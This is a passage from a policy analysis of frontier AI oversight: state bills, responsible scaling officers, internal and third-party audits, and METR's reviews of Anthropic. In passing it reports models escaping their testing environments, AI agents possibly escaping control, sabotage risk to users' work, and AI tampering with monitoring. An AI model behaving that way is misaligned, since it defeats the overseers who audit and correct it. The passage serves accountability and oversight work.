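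The evaluators may therefore do more than the emergency orders at this stage. The state would assign them to a company rather than to a particular model, so an evaluator could already be working there when the company planned its next training run. She could ask who had the authority to halt the run and whether anyone had tested the shutdown procedure. If the procedure did not work, an emergency order issued six weeks later would not help much.

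### SB 27's monthly computing reports

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate the pace of development. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. They would have to publish monthly reports on how they divided their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. From April 1, 2027, the bill would also cap the share they could use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait.

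SB 27 requires independent verification of the monthly reports, but only from October 1, 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they criticize the 18-month gap in which the regulator would have no auditing power of its own. They also point out that each developer could choose how to measure its computing power, and would naturally pick whichever method made its research share look smallest. An auditor could then confirm that a company had applied its method correctly without learning whether the method was fair. A standard method would make the audit more useful, and legislators could add one without changing the rest of the bill.

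### Supporters and objections

AB 1 is new but already has powerful supporters. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a coauthor, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both bills with Encode AI and Secure AI Project. Bonta's support matters because his office enforces SB 53 and knows what it cannot do under current law. He told Newsweek that AB 1 was "vitally needed".

Several employees of the companies AB 1 would regulate also support it. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who backs both bills, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called them urgent and hoped Google would support them. Both were speaking for themselves. Mowshowitz also strongly endorses AB 1, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems.

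He expects critics to call the bills regulatory capture, meaning that rules aimed at frontier companies would end up protecting them from competitors. He replies that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, since the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories. That is a good answer for small companies, which would escape the heaviest duties, but it is less convincing for a developer that spends $110 million a year on frontier research. Such a company might have to host an evaluator just as OpenAI would, with far fewer people to answer the evaluator's questions. The state could reduce this problem by assigning one evaluator to several developers of this size.

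Dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments have made it harder to argue, as critics of SB 53 did in 2025, that there is too little evidence of danger to justify regulation. Companies would have a stronger objection on security grounds, because an evaluator who can see everything is an attractive target for spies. But they already give thousands of employees and contractors some access to their systems, and the state could vet evaluators at least as carefully.

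A greater threat to the bill may come from Washington, since the FRONTIER Act would bar new state requirements for outside assessments.

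## Responsible officers and internal audit inside AI companies

No state has enacted a law that requires an AI company to put one senior person in charge of its safety framework, so each company has made its own arrangements. An embedded evaluator who learned that Anthropic was about to skip a promised test could report it to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, but at most other frontier developers, the evaluator would first have to find out whom to tell.

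### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic committed to creating the post of Responsible Scaling Officer before any of the bills were introduced. The commitment was in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 five months later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the officer responsible for carrying out the policy. The latest version took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. The officer approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, ensures the work has enough resources, and reviews major contracts. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, decides what its wording means, and receives reports of violations.

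The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. If both must agree, the officer can stop a release by refusing. But the policy does not specify what happens when they disagree, or who the officer reports to. It also does not list starting a training run among the decisions that need the officer's approval, so an officer who wanted to delay one would have to argue that it was "relevant".

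After the two approve a risk report, they must promptly send it, with their decision and any internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The directors therefore normally learn of a decision after it is made. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

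The policy does not name the officer. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the role from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. A senior scientist can judge whether a test is good, and colleagues will listen to him. But he may also have to delay models that his own researchers have spent months building.

Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of shares and, with the employees, can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for a public share offering. A founder serving as responsible officer is harder for colleagues to ignore than a hired compliance officer would be, but also harder for the Trust to restrain.

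Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and covers California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If the chief executive overruled the officer, California could probably penalize the company for breaking its framework only if those documents gave the officer the same powers.

### Who decides at the other companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compared the published frameworks of twelve companies for the organization SaferAI. It found that only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. The entries below for the other five companies describe their 2025 frameworks, and some of those companies may have reorganized since.

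| Company | Responsible person or body | Power to stop training or release | Link to the board | Separate from research and product work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Responsible Scaling Officer, not named in the policy | Decides jointly with the chief executive | Sends decisions and risk reports to the board | No, at least when Kaplan took over |
| OpenAI | No single officer; Safety Advisory Group | Group recommends; company leaders decide | Board safety committee can demand reports; board can reverse decisions | Advisers may be; the leaders who decide are not |
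| Google DeepMind | Unspecified "governance function" | Unclear who holds it | No board risk committee described | Unclear |
| Meta | A leadership team | Company leaders | No board risk committee described | Probably not |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives; a Chief Responsible AI Officer | The designated executives | No board risk committee described | Unclear |
| xAI | Few details | Company "may" shut a system down | No structured reporting described | Unclear |

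OpenAI's arrangement is the most developed after Anthropic's. If a test of a model's biological weapons risk were running late, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could recommend waiting. The company's leaders could reject that advice or decide without consulting the group. A board committee oversees them, and the board can reverse their decision, but only if the directors hear about it in time. One advantage of a group over a single officer is that a chief executive can more easily wear down or replace one person than several, but each member can also assume that someone else will object.

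An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that reviewed safety decisions. The next version replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can no longer tell which body would consider the late test.

Microsoft's framework gives risk decisions to designated senior executives, which comes close to what SB 1047 would have required. The framework also mentions a Chief Responsible AI Officer but, according to Stelling and colleagues, does not clearly define that officer's duties.

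They also found it unclear whether Anthropic's officer is meant to make decisions or to challenge them. The policy suggests both. An officer who approves a release, interprets the rules for it and receives complaints about it cannot be the only check on whether the company followed those rules.

### What internal auditors do

Internal auditors are supposed to provide that further check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adapts a profession that dates from the 1930s and is now standard at listed companies and banks.

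At a frontier developer, the research and product teams build the models and operate most of the controls on them. The safety team and any responsible officer set rules, run tests and object to problems. Internal auditors, who report to the board, should do none of this work, because they have to check it. Their head, the chief audit executive, proposes an audit plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board or one of its committees approves it.

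The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies another reason to set up an internal audit function. Companies that sign the code must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and must report the results to the board or its equivalent. The code does not require the assessor to be an internal auditor, but an existing audit function would be an obvious choice.

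Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects of an audit into three levels:

- **Model:** whether the biological weapons test would actually detect a dangerous ability, and whether the filters on the model's answers work against determined users. These audits are the most direct, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly.
- **System:** whether the company would notice someone copying the weights, and whether it could contain the damage. Auditors can borrow established methods from information security.
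- **Governance:** whether the right person approved a release, with the right information, and whether anyone could object. These audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest.

A governance audit is the natural way to find out whether a responsible executive has real authority, but it is not enough alone. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but its staff left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the procedures would have judged Equifax too favorably.

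A company can staff internal audit with its own employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the systems and can keep secrets inside the company, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows less about the company and may hope to sell other services to it. The British bank Monzo began with an outside firm, then combined it with its own staff, and by 2024 did most of the work in-house. Gomez and colleagues favor keeping an internal chief audit executive who can bring in specialists. This seems sensible for a frontier developer, because the chief audit executive can keep the most sensitive material inside the company while an outside biologist examines the weapons test.

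Timing the audits is harder. Companies in other industries usually audit their riskiest areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major AI model releases. A yearly audit could describe controls on a model that the company has replaced three times. They suggest keeping annual audits for governance and adding rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or sudden change. Software can continuously check some controls, such as access logs, but someone then has to audit the software.

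### One audit from plan to follow-up

The earlier example of a contractor and a ninth engineer can show how this works. Suppose a developer plans to begin training a new model on June 1, and an outside security company runs the system that will store its weights. The new model has no weights to steal yet, but the system already holds the previous model's.

The developer's framework allows eight named people to copy weights. Each must give a written reason and get approval from one of the developer's employees, and access must end automatically after eight hours. October 2024 plans on Anthropic's policy page describe similar controls, including temporary access, a stated justification and an employee's approval (Anthropic, 2026).

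In January the chief audit executive ranks theft of model weights among the company's largest risks and proposes auditing the storage system before training starts. The board's risk committee approves the proposal. The audit mostly examines the storage system, but it also covers who at the developer is responsible for the contractor.

The auditors begin in April by asking whether the controls would work if everyone followed them. They find that the contract does not require the security company to report staff changes, so the list of eight could go out of date without the developer knowing. This is a design weakness even if no one has misused it.

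Next they check whether people followed the rules. The access log records 46 occasions in the past 90 days when someone opened access to the weights. They compare each with the list, the written reason, the approval and the closing time. Forty-three are in order. The other three belong to an engineer covering for a colleague on leave, and his access once stayed open for 19 days.

The auditors need the logs and settings for this work, but not the weights. They can read the logs and settings in what Gomez and colleagues call a clean room, a computer environment that has no outside connection, prevents anyone from copying material out, and records everything the auditors do.

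The log records what happened but not why, so the auditors interview the contractor's shift manager. He explains that the developer's approver took two days to answer requests, and that he kept the system running by using an emergency setting meant for outages. Disciplining the engineer would therefore fix very little.

The chief audit executive should tell the head of security the same day, rather than wait for her report, so that his team can close the access and find out whether the engineer copied anything. Her report then records the weakness and who has to fix it.

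| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Finding | For 19 days, an engineer outside the authorized list could copy the weights without the developer's approval |
| Impact | Someone who stole his account could have taken the previous model, and could take the new one once training starts |
| Recommendation | Appoint a second approver; make the emergency setting alert the developer; require the contractor to report staff changes |
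| Management's response | Agrees; will finish by May 15 |
| Owner | Head of security |

On May 20 the auditors return. They read the amended contract, check every entry in the log since the change, and ask the shift manager to use the emergency setting while they watch. They close the finding if the developer's staff receive an alert and can cut off the access, but would not close it just because the head of security said he had dealt with it.

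If the alert still does not work on June 1, the chief audit executive cannot stop the training run. She can tell the board committee that management intends to start the run with a serious weakness unfixed, and the directors can order a delay, but she may have to wait for the next board meeting. A responsible officer with power over training could act sooner, but might not know about the 19 days without the audit.

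An officer who reviews major contracts, as Anthropic's does, could also make sure in advance that the security company must let the auditors inspect its records.

### How the published frameworks score

Few companies had publicly committed to anything like this when Stelling and colleagues compared the companies' frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them and governing the process. They scored each company on each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent. One researcher scored governance, another scored the remaining three areas, and two more checked the results for consistency.

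Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The median governance score was 20 percent, but a company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would score 75 percent, the widest gap in any of the four areas. Companies could close much of this gap by adopting provisions that at least one of them has already published.

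| Company | Score for internal audit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | Places the framework under company procedures that include "independent internal audit" |
| G42 | 25% | Promises independent internal audits of compliance |
| Anthropic | 25% | Promises compliance reviews but specifies no audit function |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | Mentions governance reviews without saying who does them |
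| xAI | 10% | Promises to review its own adherence, but not independently |
| OpenAI, Meta and five others | 0% | No commitment found |

These percentages measure companies' written commitments, not their practices. Microsoft's score of 50 percent rests largely on a reference to its general corporate procedures, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether its auditors examine AI risks or only paperwork. Meta scored zero even though, as a large listed company, it very probably has many internal auditors. Its framework does not commit them to checking its frontier models.

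The ranking also depends on what one wants from an audit. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, lost marks because its auditors would check only compliance, not whether the controls work. But a legislator who mainly wants to know whether companies keep their promises might prefer G42's specific commitment to Microsoft's general one. The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which is a reason to treat G42's scores with some caution.

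The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy. The 2026 version would probably score about the same on internal audit. Anthropic promises to "regularly conduct an internal review" of how it implements the policy, but does not say who will do it, whether they will be independent of the teams they review, or whether the board will see the result. A third party will also check roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures.

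A 2024 review of this kind at Anthropic shows why independence matters. The company found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal, published the lapses, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Few companies have been as candid, and the longer interval may well have been right, but Anthropic was loosening a deadline it had itself missed. An auditor who reported to the board could have given the directors a second opinion before they accepted the change.

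Anthropic has improved how staff can report violations. Staff can now go to at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board receives an update every quarter. If a complaint is about the officer, at least one director must be able to receive it. These measures help when an employee notices a problem, whereas an auditor looks for problems that nobody has noticed or wants to report.

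The White House accord may soon lead to more change than the revised frameworks have. All the companies in the first table except Microsoft signed it and promised to form internal teams to check their controls by December 31, 2026. If those teams resemble the function that Gomez and colleagues describe, that should appear in the next versions of the frameworks.

### Access, independence and legal privilege

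Internal auditors' greatest advantage is access. They already work inside the company's security system, so they can examine an unreleased model or talk to its testers without negotiating terms. An outside auditor in Illinois, by contrast, may find that the developer restricts her notes. Internal auditors also stay at the company, so they can check in September whether the contractor's emergency setting still triggers an alert, and they will recognize excuses they have heard before.

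Internal auditors' main weakness is that they depend on the company they audit. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see internal audits as "marking one's own homework". Reporting to the board helps, but less so when the company's founders dominate the board. Pay is another problem, because employees at AI companies often hold shares that could lose value if a launch is delayed. The board, rather than the chief executive, should hire the chief audit executive, set her pay, and decide whether to dismiss her. It should also avoid pay that rewards her for on-time launches.

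Good auditors will be hard to find, particularly for audits of the models themselves. The people best able to judge a biological weapons test are often the ones who designed it, and they should not audit their own work. A company could assign them to other audits until some time has passed, or hire outside specialists. The shortage is a weaker reason not to audit access to model weights, since experienced information security auditors can already do most of that work.

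Legal privilege may be the most awkward limit on internal audit. American law generally lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if the communications were made to get legal advice. Routine audit reports usually do not qualify. If someone later stole the new model through the contractor's emergency setting, a report warning of that weakness would be valuable evidence against the company. Its lawyers might therefore want to commission sensitive audits themselves, or advise the auditors to write less down.

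This has some merit, because employees may speak more freely to an auditor whose notes will stay confidential. But a company can lose that protection by showing the report to outsiders, which gives it a reason to keep the report from regulators and outside auditors. For a similar reason, Anthropic's policy lets the company withhold material from outside reviewers if sharing it would endanger the legal right to keep it confidential, though Anthropic expects this to be uncommon.

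Privilege would not protect the underlying facts, such as the access log. A company could reasonably reserve privilege for investigating specific incidents, for example to find out whether the ninth engineer copied anything, and let its auditors report on routine controls without it. If the company sent every audit through its lawyers instead, the board might still learn about the 19 days, but an outside auditor would have to find them again.

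## What a third-party audit can and cannot establish

An outside auditor could find those 19 days in an afternoon if the company gave her the access log, but she probably never would if she had only its written policy and an hour with the head of security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits by the auditor's time and access, so that readers know how far to rely on the result. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI companies, so they know the work well and would also benefit from more of it.

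One definition of frontier AI auditing is third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Those standards include the developer's own policies, the law and industry best practices. An audit under this definition therefore goes further than a compliance audit and includes part of an adequacy assessment.

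The audit also covers the company as a whole, because a true finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". An auditor might correctly report that a public chatbot refuses to discuss biological weapons, while the developer's researchers use a version without filters. Or she might confirm that the public service is secure, while the model's weights are stored on a poorly guarded server.

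### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could conclude | What she could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outside testing of several model versions; organization chart; the company's written statements | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
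| 2, moderate | Months | Some access to models' internals; samples of test logs; decision records; interviews across departments | The company's test results can be reproduced, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | The company has had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
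| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections; several independent teams | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year and the two highest levels no earlier than 2027.

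In the case of the skipped biological weapons test, a level 1 auditor would probably accept a statement that the company had run its tests. A level 2 auditor would choose some of the tests and try to reproduce them. If she chose the skipped one, she would find nothing to reproduce. The annual audit in Illinois needs roughly level 2 depth to be useful, but the act does not specify a level of assurance. A cheap auditor might do little more than level 1 and still report that the company had substantially complied.

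Much of the scheme comes from older fields. Accountants distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance, and some other fields would not call a level 1 engagement an audit. Level 4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties, in which each side assumes the other may cheat. Companies in many industries also share confidential information with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict terms, which weakens the argument that AI developers have too many secrets to let auditors in.

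AI auditing was well behind this at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, ran one-off tests, and paid little attention to how companies made decisions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best-documented attempt at a deeper audit is by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. In October 2025 Anthropic showed METR an unredacted draft of a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage their users' work. Brundage and colleagues count the resulting *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) among the first level 1 audits.

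Some later reviews were still quite limited. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions.

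METR went much further in a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, which outsiders don't normally see.

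*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's study therefore had the duration and interviews of a level 2 audit, but not the hands-on testing.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

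METR also compared its evidence with what Anthropic had told the public in August. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but said it was less than double. METR also read a private version. Brinsa reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 based on one leading indicator.

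Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that the company appeared to have crossed the acceleration threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

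No auditor could have determined whether the true figure in July was 1.97 or 2.03, because the choice of method alone changed the estimate by far more than that difference. But METR could establish that the public report sounded more certain than the private one. An auditor can often check whether a company has described its own evidence fairly, even without being able to tell whether the company's conclusion is right.

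### What the redactions hid

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

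Readers can therefore check METR's reasoning about the benchmark scores but not much of the rest. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the research among the missing parts. A reader who wants to know whether the acceleration will continue needs that analysis more than the benchmark scores. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

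Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who by then was its Responsible Scaling Officer again, publicly defended the redactions. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the missing details made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. That argument is reasonable for a company that says the industry is moving too fast, but the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted.

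Redaction had been less of a problem in the spring, when METR examined the risk that AI agents inside four companies might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the omissions it notes, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access may make this problem worse, because the evidence most informative about a company's research is often what its competitors most want to see.

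### How this differs from a legal audit

Anthropic had invited METR to answer a research question. A statutory compliance auditor would instead check whether the company had followed its framework and whether senior personnel had the authority to enforce it. The auditor would need to estimate the pace of the company's research only if the framework promised to measure it.

An auditor in Illinois will have a legal right to the materials it reasonably needs, whereas METR depended on Anthropic's consent. The auditor's findings could also help the Attorney General prove a violation. METR's findings had no legal consequence, although they may have put some pressure on Anthropic before it amended its filing.

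METR's terms were better than the Illinois rules on redactions. In Illinois, the company will explain its own redactions, whereas METR could state independently whether its conclusions depended on material Anthropic had removed. Legislators could give statutory auditors the same right with almost no added burden.

### Who pays, and who chooses

Under most of the bills, the company chooses and pays its auditor, who may worry about losing next year's contract over a harsh report. The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions.

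About half of the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent staff recheck some of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

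The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the rechecks. A second inspector can also check a pollution reading by taking another, but nobody can remeasure whether an executive had enough authority at some earlier date. Still, the result is a strong reason to have the government assign some or all of the reviewers, as under AB 1 or ARI's proposal, rather than use the arrangement in Illinois.

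Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to keep companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. At level 3 and above, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. Below level 3, auditors would disclose financial relationships and avoid depending on one client.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, but it acknowledges that several AI companies have given it access and free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. An evaluator funded by donations still depends on the companies' goodwill, because it cannot do this work if they deny it access. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence more than a larger donation would.

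### Conflicts of interest

On October 15, while the acceleration study was still under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them received company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can redact some sensitive findings.

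Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the companies they examine, but personal connections are harder to rule out. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

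METR's published work gives some reason to doubt that these ties have made it lenient. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim about the risks of automated research, and in November it disagreed with the company again. Gyges argues more convincingly that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, so METR could lose its desks even if it is entirely honest.

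The proposed remedy for personal ties is a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. This would help, but it would shrink an already small pool of candidates, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. A sensible first step would be to bar auditors from examining a former employer for a couple of years but let them examine its competitors.

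### Too few auditors

METR's study took about 27 person-weeks and addressed one question at one company. An auditor who spent as long on each of the ten topics in an Illinois framework would need five or six people for a year. Some topics would take much less time, and auditing five large developers might require only thirty specialists. But they would have to understand biology, information security or the training of frontier models well enough to challenge people who work in those fields.

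Cost is a smaller obstacle. A $1 million level 2 audit would cost 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just large enough to need one in Illinois. The maximum penalty for a first failure to have an audit is also about $1 million, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for a good audit.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting one lead auditor take responsibility for the whole report while hiring specialists for particular parts. They also want an accreditation program with separate endorsements for separate skills, so that a good security firm could start auditing the protection of model weights without expertise in biological weapons. Anthropic already divides the work similarly, with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among its evaluators.

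### Protecting secrets

A company can reduce the risk of leaks by letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive documents, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarize or analyze material that the company does not want any outsider to read. That would save time, but the auditor would have to trust both the model and whoever chose the documents.

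None of this helps the public check the auditor's work. The usual compromise is to publish a redacted report and give the full text to the board and sometimes a regulator. No law required Anthropic to give any official the full text of METR's report. Mowshowitz urged Congress to read the unredacted version and to subpoena the company if necessary. A rule that sent every full report to a technically competent public office would be more reliable than counting on Congress to request each one, though the office would need to keep the reports secure.

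### No agreed standards

Auditors of AI companies have few settled rules on how much evidence is enough. METR criticized the staff survey in the February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, but a less demanding reviewer might have accepted it. Although the acceleration threshold includes a precise number, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 suggests that two competent auditors could apply it to the same records and disagree.

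Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The new body would write standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. The Gujarat experiment supports rechecking auditors' work, since auditors there knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

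Audits of simple facts, such as whether a promised test took place, need not wait for such a body.

### Systems that change between audits

A developer can keep the same model and still change how dangerous it is by loosening a filter, connecting a new tool or giving it access to another database. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and warn that it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days. In its August risk report, for example, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it lowered its assessment of its past protection against chemical and biological risks.

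A gap of that length could begin the week after one annual audit and end before the next. Both auditors would correctly find that the filter worked, and the second would learn about the gap only if she examined records from the months between the audits.

Brundage and colleagues recommend much the same mix of annual, event-driven and automated checks that Gomez and colleagues propose for internal audit. They also want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. For example, an auditor's approval of a model with a particular filter would lapse when the company replaced the filter. Companies may resist this because they prefer certificates that last, but customers would have a much better idea of how far they could rely on a certificate.

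### Testing an executive's authority

The responsible executive's power within the company changes more slowly than the filters do, so an annual audit suits it fairly well. A level 1 auditor could review the executive's job description and the organization chart. A level 2 auditor could also compare release checklists, decision records and escalation logs with staff accounts of how the company really made its decisions.

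| Subject | What the auditor would examine | What should worry her |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The framework, the board's resolutions and the rules on who may approve a training run or release | The executive can advise a delay but needs someone else's consent to order one |
| Budget | The staff, money and computing time she asked for, and what she received | The head of research can reassign her testers when a launch is near |
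| Access | Her system permissions, meeting invitations and contractors' records; the date she learned of each decision | She hears about a launch from the announcement to all staff |
| Recorded objections | Logs, messages and signed checklists | She objected to nothing in a year when several tests were late |
| Decisions overruled | Each delay she asked for, who refused it, why, and whether the board knew | Nobody wrote down the reason, or the reason was always the launch date |

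For the late weapons test, the auditor would work backward from the release record to establish when the testers first missed a deadline, when the executive found out, whether the executive asked for a delay, and who refused it. If the testers warned the product team on February 3 and the executive heard about it on February 27, her right to stop a March 1 launch was of little use. The company would need to improve her access to information before giving her more formal power.

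Sampling works badly here because there are few important decisions. If a company made twelve major releases in a year and the executive was overruled on one of them, an auditor who picked four at random would have a one in three chance of seeing it. She should review all twelve, along with every training run that the framework covers. She should also interview staff, without a manager in the room, about disputes that never reached the official log.

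Written objections are easy to misread. An executive with no recorded objections may have had nothing to object to, or may have given up. If she objected five times and was overruled each time, she may have had no influence, or the chief executive may have been right each time. The auditor would have to look at the reasons and at what happened afterward, and compare the log of objections with the number of late tests and broken rules found elsewhere in the audit.

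The auditor could also ask for a demonstration. The executive might order a pause in a minor training run, or cut off a research model's access to company systems, while the auditor timed the process and noted whose permission the executive needed. The auditor could similarly ask a contractor for its access logs. An exercise would not prove that the executive could stop a launch worth billions of dollars, but it would quickly show if her authority existed only on paper.

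Informal influence is harder to test, because a founder with a vague mandate may have more power than a hired officer with a written veto. The auditor should therefore describe how each dispute ended, not just report that the company has "empowered" someone.

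## Personal liability for executives: proposals for AI and the record in other industries

An auditor might report that the head of product overruled the responsible executive and released a model without its promised biological weapons test. California, New York or Illinois could then seek a penalty from the company, but their frontier AI laws would not require either person to pay. In an October essay for Fortune, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) calls this a gap that needs filling.

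Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, a hair growth supplement company, and now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. He writes that AI leaders can make billions from decisions that put everyone else in danger, while a corporate fine is "just another line item". He would penalize leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks, who underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He doesn't want to punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

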